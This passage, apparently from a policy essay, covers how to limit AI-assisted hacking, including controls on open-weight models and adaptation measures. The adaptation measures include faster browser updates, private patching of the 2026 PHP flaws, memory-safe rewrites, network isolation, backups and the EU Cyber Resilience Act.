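The fastest measures cover only models that developers can already control. The June directive took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch off its own service. It would have been useless against GLM-5.3 a day after Z.ai published the weights. Chip controls do affect the Chinese developers, but they take months or years to work and limit a model's harmless abilities along with its hacking skills. The EU has the best legal reach over open models, but its enforcement is weak against a company with no business there.

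Prosecution avoids some of these problems because it targets the attacker instead of the model. The June order told the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. This approach covers every kind of model and does not burden law-abiding users, but it reaches only criminals whom the police can identify and arrest, so it may deter a teenager in Ohio more than a state-backed group abroad.

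In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the American government spend tens of billions of dollars on safer open-weight models. The government would promise to pay developers whose models met set standards for performance and safety, and its agencies would favour those models when they needed to run a model themselves. Hedlin also wants American researchers to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove, then share them with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

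Safer American models would help honest users who now depend on Chinese ones, but an attacker could still choose a less restricted model. The plan's effect on misuse therefore depends on whether Chinese developers adopt the safeguards. Hedlin argues that Chinese developers would be more likely to agree to common standards if both countries had frontier open-weight models, because each government would then be limiting its own companies. At present, an American proposal to restrict open weights could look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

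The Chinese government could act without waiting for such an agreement. It has authority over Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and could stop them from publishing their next weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts think it might change its policy if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that had adopted these models as insurance against an American shutdown would then keep their copies but get no further updates from the developers.

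## What reduces the harm if the capability spreads anyway?

Software makers and computer owners can fix flaws sooner, write safer software and prepare to recover from break-ins. These measures, which researchers call adaptation, can reduce the harm people do with models already in circulation, whatever governments decide about future models.

### The case for adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. It compares this to climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others prepare for the warming that happens anyway. As training gets cheaper, controls on AI models have to cover more and smaller developers, perhaps eventually individuals. Controls also block some good uses of a model, but protecting a hospital against attacks does not.

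In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments can keep track of the most advanced models because few developers can afford to train them. She thinks a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, is much harder to contain because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

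Toner therefore wants society to prepare during what she calls the adaptation buffer:

*adaptation buffer = date when the capability is widely available − date when defenders can clearly foresee it*

The buffer can be longer than the capability lag, because a good forecast may come before any model has the skill. Better forecasts and limited delays in releasing models openly both lengthen it. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how a whole economy would recover from a major attack. She presents these as sketches, since she is not a security expert. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, or that somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

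### Three ways to limit the harm from one flaw

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds.

A recent emergency shows all three. WordPress and many other systems for running websites use the programming language PHP. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 PHP's maintainers fixed two flaws that could give an attacker full control of a web server, and that nearly 70% of websites needed the update. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 the security firm Calif,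 with help from AI, wrote working exploits.

| Category | Aim | Measures against the PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Fewer attempts | Keeping the details private until the fix is ready; prosecuting attackers |
| Defence | Fewer successes | Installing the update; filtering out attacks; taking a site offline until it is safe |
| Remedy | Less damage per success | Restoring a clean copy of the site; replacing stolen passwords; warning customers |

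Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, started filtering out attacks about 11 hours before the update came out. Owners also took hundreds of sites offline, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). Nine days later, Whittaker judged that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted".

Many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). With an up-to-date list of their organisation's software, they could have found out in minutes whether they used PHP. Greig notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions no longer get updates from the project, so anyone still using them had to upgrade or find another source of fixes.

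Because the three kinds of measure act at different stages, their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers try to break into 500 websites, succeed at 20% of them and cause $50,000 of damage each time, for a total of $5 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage per break-in, the total falls to $625,000, an eighth of the original. Halving any one of the three saves the same amount, so it makes sense to start with whichever is cheapest to halve.

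### Shipping fixes every week

Browser makers responded to faster exploits by releasing updates more often. Until May 2026, Firefox had a major release every four weeks with one scheduled update in between, and finished fixes sometimes waited weeks. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced a weekly slot for shipping fixes, which Mozilla could skip when it had nothing ready. Firefox's major releases moved to a two-week cycle on 1 September. Google's Chrome moved to a two-week cycle a week later, according to *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026). Chrome also gets weekly security updates, and by July Google was testing two a week.

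If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, it waits on average for half the time between releases:

*average exposure = days between releases ÷ 2 + days until the user restarts*

For a user who takes five days to restart the browser, the average wait for a fix is 19 days with a release every four weeks and 8.5 days with one every week. Releasing twice a week lowers it only to 6.75 days, because five of those days are spent waiting for the restart. If the user restarted after one day, the average would be 4.5 days even with weekly releases.

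Google is also trying to reduce the delay before users restart Chrome to apply an update. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says Chrome's engineers can take as little as one or two days to assess, fix, test and release a change, and that waiting for users to restart can add significantly to the risk. On Apple computers, Chrome now restarts by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs, so that most updates would not need a restart.

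Frequent software releases are hard on the people who support them. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) reports that support questions rise by 30% on average in the first ten days after a release. Those ten days are about a third of a four-week release cycle but about 70% of a two-week one, and Mozilla acknowledges that its volunteers may burn out.

### Keeping fixes private until they ship

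Releasing a fix faster does less good if attackers can study it while developers are still discussing it. Willison (2026) recounts that Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw his website probed for a flaw about ten minutes after someone shared the patch for discussion. Schneier quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they handle security problems. Among other changes, Madhavapeddy proposes writing fixes in private and releasing updates continuously.

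The PHP maintainers did work in private, and the timeline Willison reproduces shows the value and limits of doing so. The security firm Wiz reported its findings on 24 August, but the maintainers did not acknowledge them until 21 September and released the fix 58 days after the report. Public discussion of the flaws began only on the last evening, when their reference numbers leaked without technical details. PHP brought the release forward by a day. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit, which helped other people write their own.

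However, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fix came out, according to InfoQ. Either someone had leaked the details or an attacker had found the flaws independently. The longer a flaw has to stay secret, the more likely attackers are to find it, because they can search the same code with similar models. Secrecy works best for the few days a team needs to write and test a fix. Nobody acknowledged Wiz's report for four weeks, which gave attackers more time without protecting users.

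When an open-source project fixes a flaw privately, fewer people can check the fix. If the work is hurried, the fix may break something or leave part of the flaw in place.

### Ending whole classes of flaw

Many serious software flaws come from mistakes in handling a computer's memory. A program written in C or C++ can accidentally read or overwrite data it should never touch. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects most code that could do this.

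Unlike fixing flaws one at a time, preventing a whole class of them works on flaws nobody has found yet, so it doesn't matter whether attackers or defenders are better at searching. It also avoids publishing individual fixes that attackers could study.

Most of Chrome is still in C++, and nobody can rewrite it quickly. Google is therefore adding protections to the old code while it writes new parts in Rust. About 97% of Chrome's own code now passes strict automatic checks for one common type of memory mistake. Another protection, for the part of Chrome that handles graphics, is meant to neutralise up to 90% of a different type of mistake, and Google accepts that it will make the browser slightly slower. Google expects such protections to bring diminishing returns within a few years. It is also replacing old code, starting with the components that have had the most bugs, such as those that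 read images and fonts.

Rust does not prevent every flaw. A program in any language can show a patient's file to the wrong doctor if its author made a mistake in the access rules. AI makes rewriting old code cheaper, and Google thinks it will allow projects that would once have taken years or never happened, but rewriting can also introduce new mistakes.

### Devices that nobody can update

While a hospital waits for a scanner's manufacturer to approve a patch, it can limit which machines can reach the scanner. If the scanner is on a separate part of the network and can exchange data only with the computer that stores its images, an intruder who takes over a receptionist's computer can't reach it directly. This also protects against flaws that nobody knows about.

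Isolation can be inconvenient because the manufacturer may no longer be able to repair the scanner remotely, and somebody has to make sure that no one reconnects it to save time. A programmer who writes as jyn would disconnect more critical systems from the internet and require an in-person visit for each update. That makes remote attacks much harder but delays every patch, so it suits a power station better than a thousand office computers.

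Organisations can also disconnect from the internet in an emergency. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that the investment bank where he worked in January 2003 cut off its internet access for a week to patch its machines against the SQL Slammer worm. Few organisations could manage a week offline today, but one that has practised working without a connection for a day has more options in the next PHP emergency.

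Some attacks will succeed, and then recovery matters most. Backups help if the intruder can't reach them and staff have practised restoring from them. Suppose a clinic loses $10,000 for each day its systems are down. If tested backups let it reopen after three days instead of 20, it saves $170,000. Backups don't help patients whose records the intruder has already copied. For larger attacks, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the electricity grid and schemes to compensate victims.

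### Decades of the same advice

Most of these measures are old. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes, issued a joint statement to business leaders. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) warns that AI will transform both attack and defence within months, and asks organisations to do five things:

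- connect fewer systems to the outside world, and isolate those that don't need a connection;
- install patches faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates;
- limit who can use critical systems, and check identities properly;
- prepare for break-ins, with a focus on containing them and recovering quickly.

The agencies concede that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Schneier writes in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that security professionals have recommended all of them for years, if not decades. He traces them back to the 1998 Senate hearing where the L0pht hackers testified.

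One reason organisations didn't follow the advice is that ignoring it often cost less than following it. For example, a break-in might cost a dental practice $60,000, and good protection might cost $3,000 a year and halve the risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the protection saves an average of $600 a year and isn't worth buying. If AI raises the risk to 20%, the same protection saves an average of $6,000 a year, which is more than it costs.

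Installing an update is also risky, so large organisations test updates first. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, thinks AI could speed this up by writing more reliable patches and testing them on a simulated copy of the organisation's systems.

The third reason is that the people who could prevent a flaw seldom suffer its consequences. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for losses, so a company that releases a carelessly made product early gains sales, while its customers bear the losses from break-ins. An article quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) sums up four decades of the industry's practice as "field it fast and fix it later".

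AI has weakened the first reason and may weaken the second, but it has done little about the third. Practice has changed most at companies such as Mozilla and Google, which write the software, control the updates and lose users if their browser gets a bad reputation. The Five Eyes statement gives everyone else a stronger warning, but it provides no funding and sets no deadlines or penalties.

### Making software makers responsible

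The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act tries to correct that third problem. It covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, from routers and cameras to browsers. A manufacturer that sells such a product in the EU must:

- design it securely and sell it without known exploitable flaws;
- fix flaws without delay and provide security updates free of charge, installed automatically by default where that is suitable;
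- support it for at least five years, unless people would normally use it for less time;
- keep a list of the software components inside it.

The Act became law in December 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and give more detail within 72 hours. The other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

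Volunteers who publish open-source software without making a business of it are exempt. Foundations that support open-source projects used commercially have lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, and face no fines. The responsibility falls mainly on companies, such as router manufacturers, that build free components into products they sell. They have to check the components, tell the maintainers about any flaws they find, and share any fixes they write with them. This is a good way to divide the work because these companies, unlike volunteers, earn money from the products.

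The Act will do little for equipment already in use. Apart from the duty to report, it does not apply to products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it will not make the manufacturer of a hospital scanner release patches any sooner. It should help most with the cheap routers and cameras that people buy from 2028.

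The Act punishes manufacturers that neglect their duties. A separate EU directive extends product liability to software sold after 9 December 2026, so people injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect. The directive covers harm to individuals but not a business's lost income, so after an attack on a clinic, a patient might have a claim but the clinic would not.

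Stronger liability would give software makers a financial reason to prevent break-ins. It would also raise prices, and a small firm that could not afford insurance might stop selling a useful product. Even careful programmers miss flaws, so it seems fairer to hold a maker liable for ignoring a known flaw or ending support early than for every successful attack.

### Help for those who can't pay

Legal duties don't help a hospital that has no one to install the updates. The programmer jyn argues that searching for flaws has become cheap, so public money should go to installing fixes, above all in hospitals and local government. Under this plan, governments would set deadlines for fixing serious flaws, pay for the work and penalise organisations that still failed to do it. A small hospital would struggle to meet a deadline without the funding, and the deadline would make it less likely that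 the money was spent on something else.

Small firms gain most from protection that someone else runs. When Cloudflare filtered out attacks on PHP, it protected many customers who had done nothing themselves. A village dentist is safer with automatic updates and a competent hosting company than with a list of instructions from five intelligence agencies.

Maintainers mostly need time. According to Willison, the file-copying program rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, and about three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. PHP runs most of the world's websites, yet The PHP Foundation (2026) depends on sponsors and grants. In 2025 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a security audit of PHP. In May 2026 the foundation announced a security team with a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source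 security to which Google and other companies had recently given $12.5 million. The work is chronically short of money because every company that uses PHP benefits from a safer version whether it contributes or not. This is a good argument for funding some of the work through taxes.

### When equipment outlasts the warning

The strongest objection to relying on adaptation is that much of the world's equipment changes too slowly. If machines last for a fixed number of years and their owners replace them at a steady rate, then:

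*share replaced during the lag = capability lag ÷ service life*

If machines last ten years and a new hacking skill becomes available for download five months after it first appears, owners replace about 4% of the machines in that time. Doubling the lag to ten months raises that to only 8%.

Other measures are much faster. The times below for isolation, rewriting and replacement are rough estimates.

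| Measure | Time needed | Possible within five months? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out attacks on a known flaw | Hours | Yes |
| Updating a browser | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Isolating old devices and testing backups | Weeks to a year | For some organisations |
| Rewriting a large program in a safer language | Years | No |
| Putting a law like the Cyber Resilience Act fully into effect | Three years | No |
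| Replacing long-lived equipment | Ten years or more | No |

Limits on access help most with the measures in the middle of the table. A hospital that needs eight months to isolate its old scanners would finish in time if the lag were ten months, but not if it were five. For this reason, Toner supports limited delays in the spread of new capabilities, though she rejects indefinite containment, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages. The programmer jyn also wants developers to restrict their strongest models to approved users, and warns that banning those models altogether would take away defenders' best tools when they need them most.

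Adaptation also makes each later release less dangerous. A scanner that an outsider can't reach today will be just as hard to reach when the next model comes out. Software written with methods that prevent a whole class of flaws stays safer as long as its developers keep using them. An organisation that only patches the flaws current models can find has to start again every few months.
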